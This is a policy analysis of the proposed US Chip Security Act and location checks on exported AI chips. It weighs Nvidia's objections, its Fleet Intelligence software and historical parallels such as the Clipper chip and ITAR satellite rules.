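Some opponents see the location check as a first step toward a kill switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that the original Senate bill told the Commerce and Defense departments to study ways of modifying illicitly acquired chips, and concludes that manufacturers would in effect install a kill switch. This conclusion skips a step, because Commerce would first have had to judge such a function appropriate. But CAIS Action Fund overstates the opposite case when it says that the Act forbids kill switches, because the clause it quotes says only that the Act does not require them.

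The plans of Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, give a suspicious buyer better evidence than either reading of the text. Foster originally wanted rules to track chips and stop them from starting up without a proper export licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act does not require the start-up block. But in November 2026 Foster said he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

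A location check could make it easier to introduce a renewable licence later, but the H100 already has the private key that both need. A buyer who fears a future licence therefore has almost as much reason to worry about an Nvidia chip without a location check as about one with it, so rejecting the Act would do little to reassure that buyer.

### Objections that do apply to location checks

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where governments, armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure keep their chips. CAIS Action Fund estimates that a ping locates a chip only to within about 50 miles (80 km), and the locations of many large data centres are already public. But an attacker could still learn a lot about a military site from a database that combined each chip's area with its owner's name.

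CAIS Action Fund replies that companies, not the government, would hold the data and would notify officials only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That may reassure an American company more than a foreign one, because a foreign government might suspect that the US government could get the data from an American company whenever it wanted.

Joseph Hoefer, who works in government relations in Washington, argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that smugglers can easily disable pings or route them through other servers. Rerouting is less effective than he suggests, because a detour only adds delay. Disabling the software is easy, but the chip then stops responding, which gives investigators a lead.

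Hoefer's complaint that honest companies would have to deal with false alarms is stronger. The IAPS trials suggest that checks might fail to confirm the location of many chips that are where they should be. Chips in the same data centre share much of their route to the internet, so one congested line could produce thousands of inconclusive results at once. The operator would have to spend time explaining these results, even though an inconclusive result is not an accusation.

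Both Hoefer and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy add that a location check does not reveal who is using a chip. They are right, and this limitation is a reason to combine location checks with the remote-access rule, but it gives a lawful buyer no reason to choose a different chip.

Trade associations object that many data centres are "air-gapped" (kept off the internet for security). A ping cannot reach chips there. CAIS Action Fund answers that such sites could use the Act's audits or certifications instead.

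This solves the legal problem, but chips can still be moved after an inspection. *The Chip Security Act* (American Security Fund and GeoComply, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that DeepSeek used thousands of Blackwell chips from data centres outside China. After server companies had inspected the installations, somebody dismantled them and shipped the chips to China. GeoComply sells location technology, so it has an interest in showing that inspections fail, but the weakness is real. If disconnecting a site were enough to avoid pings, smugglers could do it too, which strengthens the case for surprise visits.

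In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), calling them complex, costly and likely to damage trust in American chips. Three weeks later the House committee approved a version of the bill that also accepts audits and attestations, so the objection no longer applies to every way of complying.

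The Center for Cybersecurity Policy predicts that governance mechanisms would require extra components, use more power and slow processing. New security circuits might well have these effects, but a ping needs only software and the key already in the chip. A chip that stopped all other work for 10 milliseconds every hour to answer a ping would lose about 0.0003% of its time.

The objection that the technology is "untested" was stronger in March than it is now. CAIS Action Fund complains that the trade associations want the technology proven on a global scale before Congress requires it, when only a large deployment could prove it. A gradual introduction would avoid this problem, and the June amendment is a step towards one because it asks Commerce to compare the possible mechanisms first. Fleet Intelligence is used on more than 100,000 GPUs, which shows that such software can run in ordinary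 data centres, but TecnoAndroid notes that this number does not measure how well the tool detects diversion.

CAIS Action Fund also accuses the industry of having a financial motive. It estimates that smugglers moved 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024, or about $36,000–50,000 per chip, and points out that manufacturers earn money on a chip wherever it ends up. An effective check would remove some of those sales. Nvidia might lose little, however, because when chips are scarce it can sell them to lawful buyers instead.

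### How Nvidia changed its position

Reber's 2025 post accepts one kind of tracking, optional software that the user controls, and contrasts it with functions fixed in the hardware. By December 2025 Nvidia had built something close to this. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the company had privately demonstrated an optional update that used signal delays to indicate which country a chip was in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* adds that Nvidia presented the software as a way for operators to monitor their equipment, and had not formally confirmed that it could locate a chip. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026.

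On 12 November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately confirmed they could implement the bill's measures. According to Newsroom America, he recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this." They had put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account, and Foster wants the bill to pass. Still, his account is plausible, and perhaps less new than it seemed, because CAIS Action Fund had earlier quoted Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

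Eighteen days later Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence and would continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers in the region already had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

The timing suggests that political pressure influenced the decision more than any new technical evidence did. According to Martin, Nvidia's board had reportedly forced Jensen Huang to resign and reinstated him 11 days later. Huang was due to appear at a closed House hearing the day after the announcement, and Nvidia's head of legal affairs was due to appear the day after that.

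In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his prepared Senate testimony of 3 December, Huang (2026) described Fleet Intelligence as a technology to help detect and prevent smuggling, and said he now recognised that no company could stop smuggling alone. He did not repeat Reber's security objections or endorse the Chip Security Act. He said only that the government sets policy and Nvidia must comply.

The new requirement is consistent with Reber's position on kill switches, because Fleet Intelligence only reads data and cannot stop a chip. It is harder to reconcile with what he wrote about consent, because the software is no longer optional for neoclouds, even if they can inspect the code.

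Fleet Intelligence also collects far more than a ping would. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, it tracks each GPU's utilization, memory traffic, power draw, temperature and hardware faults. Over time, such data might reveal when a customer is training a model. If foreign buyers accept Fleet Intelligence, they have little reason to reject a simple location check on privacy grounds. They might still object to a legal mandate, because only the US government could relax it, whereas Nvidia can change its own terms and has to keep its customers happy.

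### The H20 and H200 in China

The best-known example supporting Nvidia's argument comes from China. On 31 July 2025, the country's cyber regulator said it had met with Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20 chip. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) connects the meeting with American efforts to introduce location tracking. In it, a senior US official says the government was discussing possible software or physical changes to chips.

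Nvidia denied the claim, and the regulator's statement offered little evidence for it. Several commenters on Schneier's post doubted that such a function would work, because a data centre can block outside messages, including a shutdown order. Blocking messages would not work against a licence that needs regular renewal.

The episode partly supports Nvidia's argument, because Washington's discussion of mechanisms was enough to give Beijing grounds for complaint. But no American law required a mechanism on the H20, and Nvidia denied that the chip had one. Dropping the Chip Security Act would therefore not protect Nvidia from similar accusations.

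It is also hard to tell whether the regulator was worried about security or wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, because either motive would explain Beijing's advice to avoid the H20. Later events involving the H200, a much faster chip from the same Hopper generation, help distinguish the two explanations. If Beijing had believed that Nvidia's chips contained a kill switch, it should have been at least as wary of the H200.

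In January 2026, Beijing allowed three of China's largest technology companies to buy H200s. The Washington Examiner, citing Reuters, describes the decision as an attempt to balance China's need for AI chips against developing its own. This fits industrial policy better than a fixed security objection. The regulator may also have had real security concerns, but Beijing was willing to set them aside to get a chip it needed.

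The approvals led to few sales, and by November Nvidia was no longer shipping the chip to China. Washington had relaxed its own policy that month, though it still barred H200 sales to Chinese state-owned enterprises and military users, according to American Security Fund and GeoComply. Because both governments restricted the trade, the low sales are almost no evidence of how many H200s Chinese companies would have bought if they had been free to choose.

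Chinese demand for other Nvidia chips is more informative. Buyers have paid large premiums for smuggled B300 servers, and Tencent had budgeted heavily for Nvidia chips before Washington restricted remote access. These companies do not act as if they expect Nvidia's chips to shut down, although those with smuggled chips can guard against this by keeping the chips offline.

| Chip | Did US law require a mechanism? | What restricted sales in China | How buyers behaved |
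|---|---|---|---|
| H20, from July 2025 | No | Beijing's security complaint and its advice to avoid the chip | Faced pressure to buy domestic chips |
| H200, 2026 | No | Permission from both governments | Three large companies got Beijing's approval to buy |
| B300, 2026 | No | The US export ban | Paid smugglers' premiums |

None of these cases directly tests a location requirement, because none of the chips was subject to one. Even if they had been, only switches caused by the requirement would count as substitution. Suppose that Beijing's policy alone would move 40 of every 100 planned Nvidia purchases to domestic chips, and that a location requirement raised the number to 45. The requirement would have caused only five of the 45 switches.

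### Buyers outside China

Nvidia has more to lose from distrust in countries where it can sell freely. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, which opposes the bill, predicts that it would raise doubts abroad about the reliability of American AI technology, and recommends more money and staff for the Commerce bureau that enforces export controls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, another opponent, expects some countries to turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones.

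The few reactions from the market are milder. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems, has its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. Its head of sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that the new US rules were "another hurdle" and worried that they could vilify an entire region. He meant mainly the November licensing rule, which adds another layer of compliance for customers who have already passed background checks. His company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

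This is some evidence that location checks could increase exports by making officials more willing to license them. But it comes from a single reseller, and resellers depend on Nvidia's goodwill and don't have to trust the chips with their own data.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which businesses buy its GPUs, to help prevent unauthorised re-exports, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. He made the request after Bloomberg reported finding Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre. The server manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a Malaysian customer. The Malaysian government may therefore see tracking as a way to keep its supply of American chips. However, identifying a chip's buyer doesn't require letting a foreign company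 monitor the chip, so the minister's request doesn't show that Malaysian operators would welcome Fleet Intelligence.

European cloud companies may care more about who sees their data. TecnoAndroid expects Nvidia's requirement to raise practical questions for them, and Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits. Governments that want AI systems under their own control may object to sending regular reports to an American company, even if the reports contain no customer data. But buyers who distrust Nvidia for this reason would probably distrust Huawei's cloud too, and Huawei has few chips to spare for export. In the next few years, these buyers are more likely to demand limits on the data or delay their orders than to switch to Chinese chips.

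Nvidia's own requirement could provide better evidence than any of these statements. Once it takes effect, analysts could compare neoclouds in a country such as Germany, where the November licensing rule does not apply, with American cloud companies that operate there without having to install the tool. If the German neoclouds cut their Nvidia orders and bought other chips while the American companies did not, Nvidia's warning about trust would be much more credible. The comparison would be harder to interpret in Malaysia, because the licensing rule is more lenient toward companies with American parents and came in the same month as Nvidia's announcement.

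## What happened under earlier rules that covered only some suppliers

Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds will take time to show how buyers respond to tracking, but the United States has previously regulated only some suppliers of a technology. In the 1990s hardly anyone bought an encryption chip that gave the police a way to decrypt communications. After 1999 a French company sold satellites that it advertised as free of US export rules, though their effect was probably smaller than American manufacturers claimed. More recently, Chinese companies on a US trade blacklist have found other suppliers but have shrunk. Buyers switched most readily when the uncovered product was about as good and its makers could quickly supply more of it, and neither is yet true of uncovered AI chips.

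### The Clipper chip and encryption exports

In the early 1990s Americans could sell each other encryption of any strength, but they needed an arms licence from the State Department to export it, or even to put free encryption software online. As Matt Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), the government made clear it would never license anything it could not break. Many companies therefore left strong encryption out of their products altogether.

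In April 1993 the government offered companies a strong cipher that they could export freely, provided they used the Clipper chip. The chip kept a spare key for the police, an arrangement called key escrow:

1. Every chip held its own secret key. Two agencies each kept one share of a copy, and neither share was any use alone.
2. When two people made a secure call, their devices agreed on a temporary key for it.
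3. Each chip encrypted the temporary key with its own secret key and sent the result along with the call and its serial number.
4. Police who intercepted the call could read the serial number, ask the agencies for both shares of that chip's key, recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

Private buyers did not have to use Clipper. They could lawfully use encryption without escrow, which was increasingly available as software.

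Only AT&T, where Blaze then worked as a researcher, built a full product around the chip. In 1992 the company had announced a telephone encryption device with no escrow. The government feared that criminals would use the device, so it persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper and promised to buy many of them. A memo published by the privacy group EPIC (1993) mentions 9,000 devices at about $1,000 each. The government was the only major customer, and most of its devices sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to Blaze's caption to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* on Flickr. Clipper was defunct by 1996.

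In 1994 Blaze published a flaw in the scheme. Users were required to send a usable copy of the temporary key, but the check that enforced this was so weak that they could get past it by trial and error. They could then use the strong cipher without letting the police decrypt their communications. The government's standards agency, NIST (1994), replied that the technology had met its design objective and that private users were free not to adopt it.

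The flaw made the front page of the *New York Times*, but Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed anyway, because the database of keys was an attractive target for thieves and because Clipper needed special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. Crypto Museum gives an initial price of $26 for a programmed chip, less than 3% of what the government paid for each telephone device. But even $26 was a lot compared with software that costs almost nothing to copy, so k was close to zero.

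The flaw might even have reduced substitution if Clipper had survived, because a buyer who can defeat a mechanism doesn't need to switch to another product. Similarly, a weak location check would drive fewer buyers to Huawei than a strong one, but it would also catch fewer smugglers.

Clipper's poor sales are weaker evidence of substitution than Nvidia's use of the example suggests. The device was expensive, and it worked only if the person at the other end of the line had one too. AT&T had also recalled the version without escrow. Many people who decided against Clipper probably kept making ordinary calls instead of switching to another encryption device.

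The limits on exporting encryption lasted a few years longer. In 1996 the US National Academies warned that they could "stimulate the growth of significant foreign competition". By the end of the decade the government had relaxed the limits, so that mass-market products with strong encryption could be exported without a special licence. Blaze gives no count of the sales that American companies lost in the meantime, but he reports that the police coped better than they had expected. In 2010 investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretap cases. It never prevented them from obtaining the evidence, since they could often get the unencrypted text from a computer at one end.

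### Satellites without American parts

The United States has regulated commercial satellites as weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) for most of the period since 1976. In 1996 it moved them to the Commerce Department's lighter rules. Soon afterwards a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. Two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, allegedly helped China find the causes of this and an earlier failure, and critics feared they had also helped China's missile programme. Congress put satellites back under ITAR, and the State Department took over licensing on 15 March 1999, according to TerraDaily.

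ITAR also applied to American parts inside foreign satellites, and the United States did not allow satellites containing them to launch on Chinese rockets. Chinese launch bids were as much as 40% below those of Western competitors, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*, so a European manufacturer that left out American parts could offer its customers a cheaper launch. The French company Alcatel began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, and China launched the first in April 2005.

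Licensing delays also deterred buyers. In Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008), an executive at Com Dev, which makes satellite components, said his company had reduced its dependence on American suppliers because the wait for licences was unacceptable. Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) reports complaints from American firms that foreign governments set contract deadlines that suppliers needing ITAR approval could not meet.

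The American market share fell sharply, though estimates differ. The figures for 2000 come from an industry study, which the Los Angeles Times also covered in *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. The figures in the last two rows come from *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020), a CSIS commentary.

| Source | Earlier US share | Later US share |
|---|---|---|
| Via Satellite, citing CSIS | 83% on average before 1999 | 50% by about 2006 |
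| Los Angeles Times | 75% on average over about a decade | 45% in 2000 |
| Hoffner, citing a 2007 government study | 63% in 1996–1998 | 41% in 2002–2005 |
| Hoffner, citing industry revenue data | | 69% in 2013 |

Alcatel's share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. In the 2007 study's survey, 202 space companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to licensing problems between 2003 and 2006. That was 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1% of its total revenue. The Space Review, drawing on conversations with satellite executives, puts the losses since 1999 at $2.5–6.0 billion. The companies wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to overstate their losses.

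Hoffner argues that ITAR was not the main cause of the decline. It coincided with the dot-com crash, which bankrupted the American satellite companies Iridium and Globalstar, and European and Chinese manufacturers were improving anyway. The American share then recovered to 69% while ITAR still applied. By 2013 the company that had taken over Alcatel's satellite business had dropped its ITAR-free range. State Department investigators also found that its most profitable "ITAR-free" model had contained American parts all along, because several suppliers had not obtained the required licences.

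The recovery is Hoffner's best evidence. His point about delays in the data helps his case less than he suggests. Manufacturers record revenue in the year of launch, often at least three years after the order, so he objects that figures for the late 1990s reflect orders from before the 1996 loosening. But with a three-year delay, the low figures for 2002–2005 would reflect orders from 1999–2002, just after the rule tightened. American firms probably lost some orders because of the rule in those years, though the crash makes it impossible to tell how many.

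The losses do not seem to have been permanent. By 2013 the American share was higher than before the rule, although analysts had said in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) that some buyers might never return.

In November 2014 the US government moved commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's rules but kept the ban on sending American parts to China. The change therefore did not help buyers who wanted an ITAR-free satellite so that they could launch it on a Chinese rocket.

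### Chinese buyers and their suppliers under chip controls

Most firm-level research on US controls concerns the Commerce Department's Entity List, which predates the 2022 chip rules. Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to a listed company, and Commerce usually refuses it.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares American companies that had Chinese customers added to the Commerce Department's Entity List or two similar lists with American companies that exported to other Chinese customers. The stock-market data cover 250 additions to these lists between 2010 and 2022, so the results mostly predate the 2022 chip rules. Affected suppliers' share prices fell by an average of 2.5% more than expected, a loss in market value of $857 million per company and $130 billion in total. Over the next three years, their revenue fell by 8.6% and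 their workforces by 6.6% relative to similar companies.

American suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers who were not on any list. They ended 50–75% more of these relationships than unaffected suppliers did, and formed 60–68% fewer new ones in China. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared future controls or resale to listed firms. A location check might reduce the fear of resale by showing that a chip had stayed where its buyer said it was.

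The listed Chinese companies replaced their lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. They also seem to have bought more from existing suppliers in other countries. But a new supplier may deliver less or sell a worse product. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that being on the Entity List reduced a Chinese firm's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%, but did not generally drive it out of business. Some of the missing revenue may have moved to new companies with the same owners, which the paper's data would not show.

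Trade figures are more direct evidence about the recent chip rules. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) examines monthly exports of 32 types of semiconductor products from 2017 to August 2024, a period that includes four rounds of US controls between 2020 and 2023.

| Exports to China | Change after US controls |
|---|---|
| Chips from the US | Down 21% |
| Chipmaking equipment from the US | No significant change |
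| Chipmaking equipment from other countries | Up 66%, or about $11 billion a year |
| Chips from other countries | Up at first, then down after about eight months |

The difference between equipment and chips is probably the best evidence here on when substitution happens. China could turn to excellent equipment makers in Europe and Japan, and EU equipment exports more than doubled, but China had no comparable source of advanced chips. Taiwan, which makes most of them, was the only other exporter whose sales of chips and equipment fell. The foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some foreign goods, makes it harder for Taiwanese firms to replace American ones.

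Bonnet and colleagues could not separate substitution from other changes at the time. Chinese factories may have been stockpiling equipment before allied governments added their own controls, and Beijing was already paying for new factories. Beijing also affects sales of finished chips. According to the newsletter AI Central, US conditions required Nvidia's H200s to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations.

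In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of certain products with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drawn up a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used importers of the 18 as a comparison group. Affected companies' imports of the restricted goods fell by about 90% from the United States and by 55% from the whole world, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the difference. But the companies spent 49% more on research and filed 41% more patent applications, and their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patent applications related to the restricted products. Patent applications do not show that products improved, and many of the patents may have had little practical value, but the increase supports the view that controls can lead to improvements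 over time in products they don't cover.

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* also argues that the recent rules have given China's push for its own chips more unity and urgency. There is less agreement about the effect on American companies. A reply to one of Crosignani's co-authors, in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, accepts that controls reduce American firms' sales but argues that these firms' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. On this view, the greater danger is that foreign firms will sell to China what American firms cannot. The equipment figures show that this danger was real. Andreas Schumacher's 2024 study for CSIS, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), found no harm to innovation at thirty firms, though lost revenue could take longer to affect research.

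### How AI chips compare

| Rule | Quality of the uncovered product | How fast supply could grow | What the rule did | Buyers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper, 1993 | Good, and much cheaper as software | Almost instantly | Added a visible control | Few private buyers chose Clipper |
| Satellite rules, 1999 | Similar | Over several years | Barred Chinese launches and delayed other sales | Some switched, but the US share recovered |
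| Chip controls: equipment | Similar or better | Within months | Denied sales | China bought much more elsewhere |
| Chip controls: advanced chips | Worse | Slowly | Denied sales | Some bought Chinese chips, others smuggled ones |
| Location check on AI chips | Worse | Slowly | Would add a visible control | Not yet known |

Satellites and the Clipper encryption chip are poor guides to the supply of substitute AI chips. Huawei's chips cost more per job than Nvidia's, and Huawei cannot make nearly enough of them, whereas a satellite manufacturer could double its market share with a handful of extra contracts. Clipper is an even poorer guide, because one programmer could distribute encryption software worldwide.

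Clipper is the closest match in how the rule worked, because the government added a control to a product that people could still buy. But Clipper let the police listen to private calls, so it is a better guide to how buyers would react to a renewable licence or a kill switch than to a ping.

The studies of Chinese companies probably overstate how much substitution a location check would cause, because a listed company had to find another supplier even if the alternative was poor, while a cloud company that could keep buying Nvidia chips and answer pings would not have to switch.

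Who supplies the alternative also matters. A telecoms company could buy a French satellite without offending the US government, but a buyer of Huawei's Ascend chips risks breaking US export rules and also has to port its software.

These obstacles could shrink if Huawei improves its chips or companies in allied countries develop their own accelerators. If the rule covered foreign products containing American parts, as ITAR did, those companies would have a reason to design their accelerators without those parts. A check that applied only to finished accelerators from American designers would avoid this problem, but it would not cover foreign accelerators.

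Com Dev's complaint about licensing delays suggests that delays add a cost beyond that of the location checks. If a $1 billion cluster lasts five years, each month of delay wastes about $17 million of its value, more than the $12.5 million a year that a worldwide network of landmark servers might cost. Commerce could therefore discourage substitution more by approving shipments quickly than by making the checks cheaper.

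## What a rule with partial coverage still achieves

Even if some buyers switch to uncovered chips, a rule can reduce the computing available to the people it targets. Partial coverage would probably help a good deal in catching smugglers and slowing China over the next few years, because Chinese chipmakers can't quickly replace what the rule removes. It would help much less in verifying an international treaty on AI. One hidden cluster can break a treaty, and inspectors might have to account for more than 99% of the world's AI computing to rule one out. The Chip Security Act would apply in countries that hold less than a fifth of that computing.

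### The leakage rate

Suppose a rule removes 100 units of covered computing from restricted users, who then gain 30 units on uncovered chips. The leakage rate, or computing gained divided by computing lost, is 30%, and the net reduction is 70 units. At 100% leakage, the rule no longer reduces these users' total computing, though it may still make computing more expensive.

Counting chips would overstate the leakage rate. If a Chinese laboratory lost ten B300s and bought ten Ascend 950DTs, it would have as many chips as before, but a 950DT has about a quarter of a B300's 16-bit speed. If the 950DTs also ran at 30% utilisation instead of the B300s' 40%, the leakage rate would be only 18%.

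Price also limits leakage. Computing on Ascend chips is estimated to cost 2.4 times as much as on the chips they would replace (k = 2.4), so a laboratory that moved its whole budget to them would get 1 ÷ 2.4, or 42%, of the computing it gave up. Leakage could exceed 42% only if the laboratory spent more or the state paid part of the bill.

A buyer who switches to uncovered chips doesn't always add to leakage. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so if a Malaysian cloud company bought 10,000 Ascend chips, buyers in China would get 10,000 fewer. Nvidia would lose a sale, but Chinese laboratories would have less computing power, at least until Huawei spent the revenue on expanding production. Leakage to restricted users as a group rises only if the rule leads someone to make more uncovered chips or use idle ones.

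### The largest run outside coverage

Two rules with the same leakage rate can have very different results. Suppose ten developers each lose all 10 of their units of computing and together buy 30 replacement units, a leakage rate of 30%. If each buys 3, the largest training run any of them can do shrinks by 70%. If one developer buys all 30, its largest run triples.

Smuggled chips could end up spread among many buyers or concentrated with one developer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a Chinese resale market with dozens of sellers, one of whom said companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. But it estimates that the Super Micro case involved about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. A single developer with all of them could have trained a model as large as Grok 4 in about four months, at the 35% utilisation assumed earlier. The indictment specifies only about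 a fifth of the servers in that case, by value, as having reached China.

The Chinese chipmaker Huawei could likewise have a small share of the world's computing power and still concentrate it in one place. So far it has not done so on the scale of the leading American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. A training run that took 100 days at Colossus 2 would take almost four years at Horinger, even with equal chip utilisation.

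### How much computing the Act would reach

American companies design nearly all of the world's AI chips, measured by computing power. The table gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a graphic that covers five vendors. The smaller shares are calculated from its figures.

| Vendor | H100 equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
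| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

A rule covering every American-designed chip anywhere in the world would therefore reach about 97% of new computing power from these vendors. The share across all vendors is a little lower, because the graphic leaves out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

A measure that only Nvidia adopts, such as Fleet Intelligence, would miss about a third of AI computing power. That gap may be growing. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. Epoch AI estimates their computing power at 2 million H100 equivalents, double the previous quarter's.

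The Act would reach far less than 97%, because it would require mechanisms only on chips that go abroad. Countries other than the United States and China have about 18% of the computing power added since 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a world total of around 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026, and 18% of that is about 3.6 million.

Even that share would take time to reach, because the Act applies only to chips exported or transferred after the rule takes effect. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the installed total grows at the same rate and nobody retires old chips, chips sold before the rule would provide 1 ÷ 2.5 = 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two. The Act would then cover 60% of the computing power in these countries after one year and 84% after two, or about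 11% and 15% of the world's total. If the rule is final at the end of December 2027, coverage would reach these levels at the end of 2028 and 2029.

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing depend on what they count. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Smuggled chips add about 3%, which brings the total close to the 10% in Epoch AI's estimate from trade records. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing.

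Ownership is also becoming more concentrated, which should make chips easier to trace. Epoch AI reports that the five largest American owners' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. But it counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so these figures do not show who trains models on those chips.

### Costs, leads and a shorter list of suspects

Supporters of partial coverage think it can help even if it doesn't stop every evader. CSET expects location checks to make smuggling harder and give investigators leads. A developer with a fixed budget who moves to Ascend chips gets 42% of the computing power the same money would otherwise buy. Since the world's new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, that is equivalent to being roughly a year behind everyone else.

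Leads are valuable because smugglers repeat themselves. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender once can reveal earlier shipments. Suppose a smuggler makes ten shipments, each with a 5% chance of exposing the scheme. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If location checks raised the chance per shipment to 15%, the total chance would be 80%. If only half of the shipments contained covered chips, the total would be 66%, so in this example covering half the shipments provides more than half the benefit.

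Location data could improve leads such as the one on Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites found the equivalent of only 86,000, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. If the missing 50,000 could have answered pings, investigators could have seen which ones still replied and roughly how far away they were.

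CSIS objects that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing reply doesn't prove diversion. This is true on any given day. If an operator with 100,000 chips leaves 2% switched off, 2,000 chips won't reply even though they are where they should be. Requiring each chip to reply once a month would remove most of these false alarms.

A rule that covers only some chips can still narrow the search for hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Chinese companies held about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be about 2% of those 4.5 million. If location checks and a registry accounted for four-fifths of the 4.5 million, the cluster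 would be 11% of the remaining chips.

### Who escapes and who pays

A rule with partial coverage is most likely to miss the most capable actors, who are also the opponents its makers worry about most. CSIS warns that a state such as China, which controls its own networks, could fake a chip's location with proxies or artificial delays. Those tricks would mostly make a chip look further away, but a state can also extract private keys, design its own accelerators or hide a data centre, none of which an ordinary company can do easily.

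Compliant companies bear the cost. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, write that the Act could bring Nvidia new compliance costs and reporting obligations. CSIS lists audits, plans for handling incidents, and coordination between legal, engineering and sales teams. Even at $12.5 million a year, the landmark servers would cost only about $3.50 per H100 equivalent if owners in the 18% shared the bill. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the staff time needed for compliance, which could cost much more.

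CSIS also expects suppliers outside the rule to grow. It says Beijing has used earlier export controls to justify large investments in chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads, and it thinks companies in Europe and Israel could sell their chips as politically neutral. It compares this to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worry that the US could control the jets through their software. Those countries could buy other fighters, but a buyer looking for a neutral accelerator has few options, since none of the five vendors in the table is European or Israeli.

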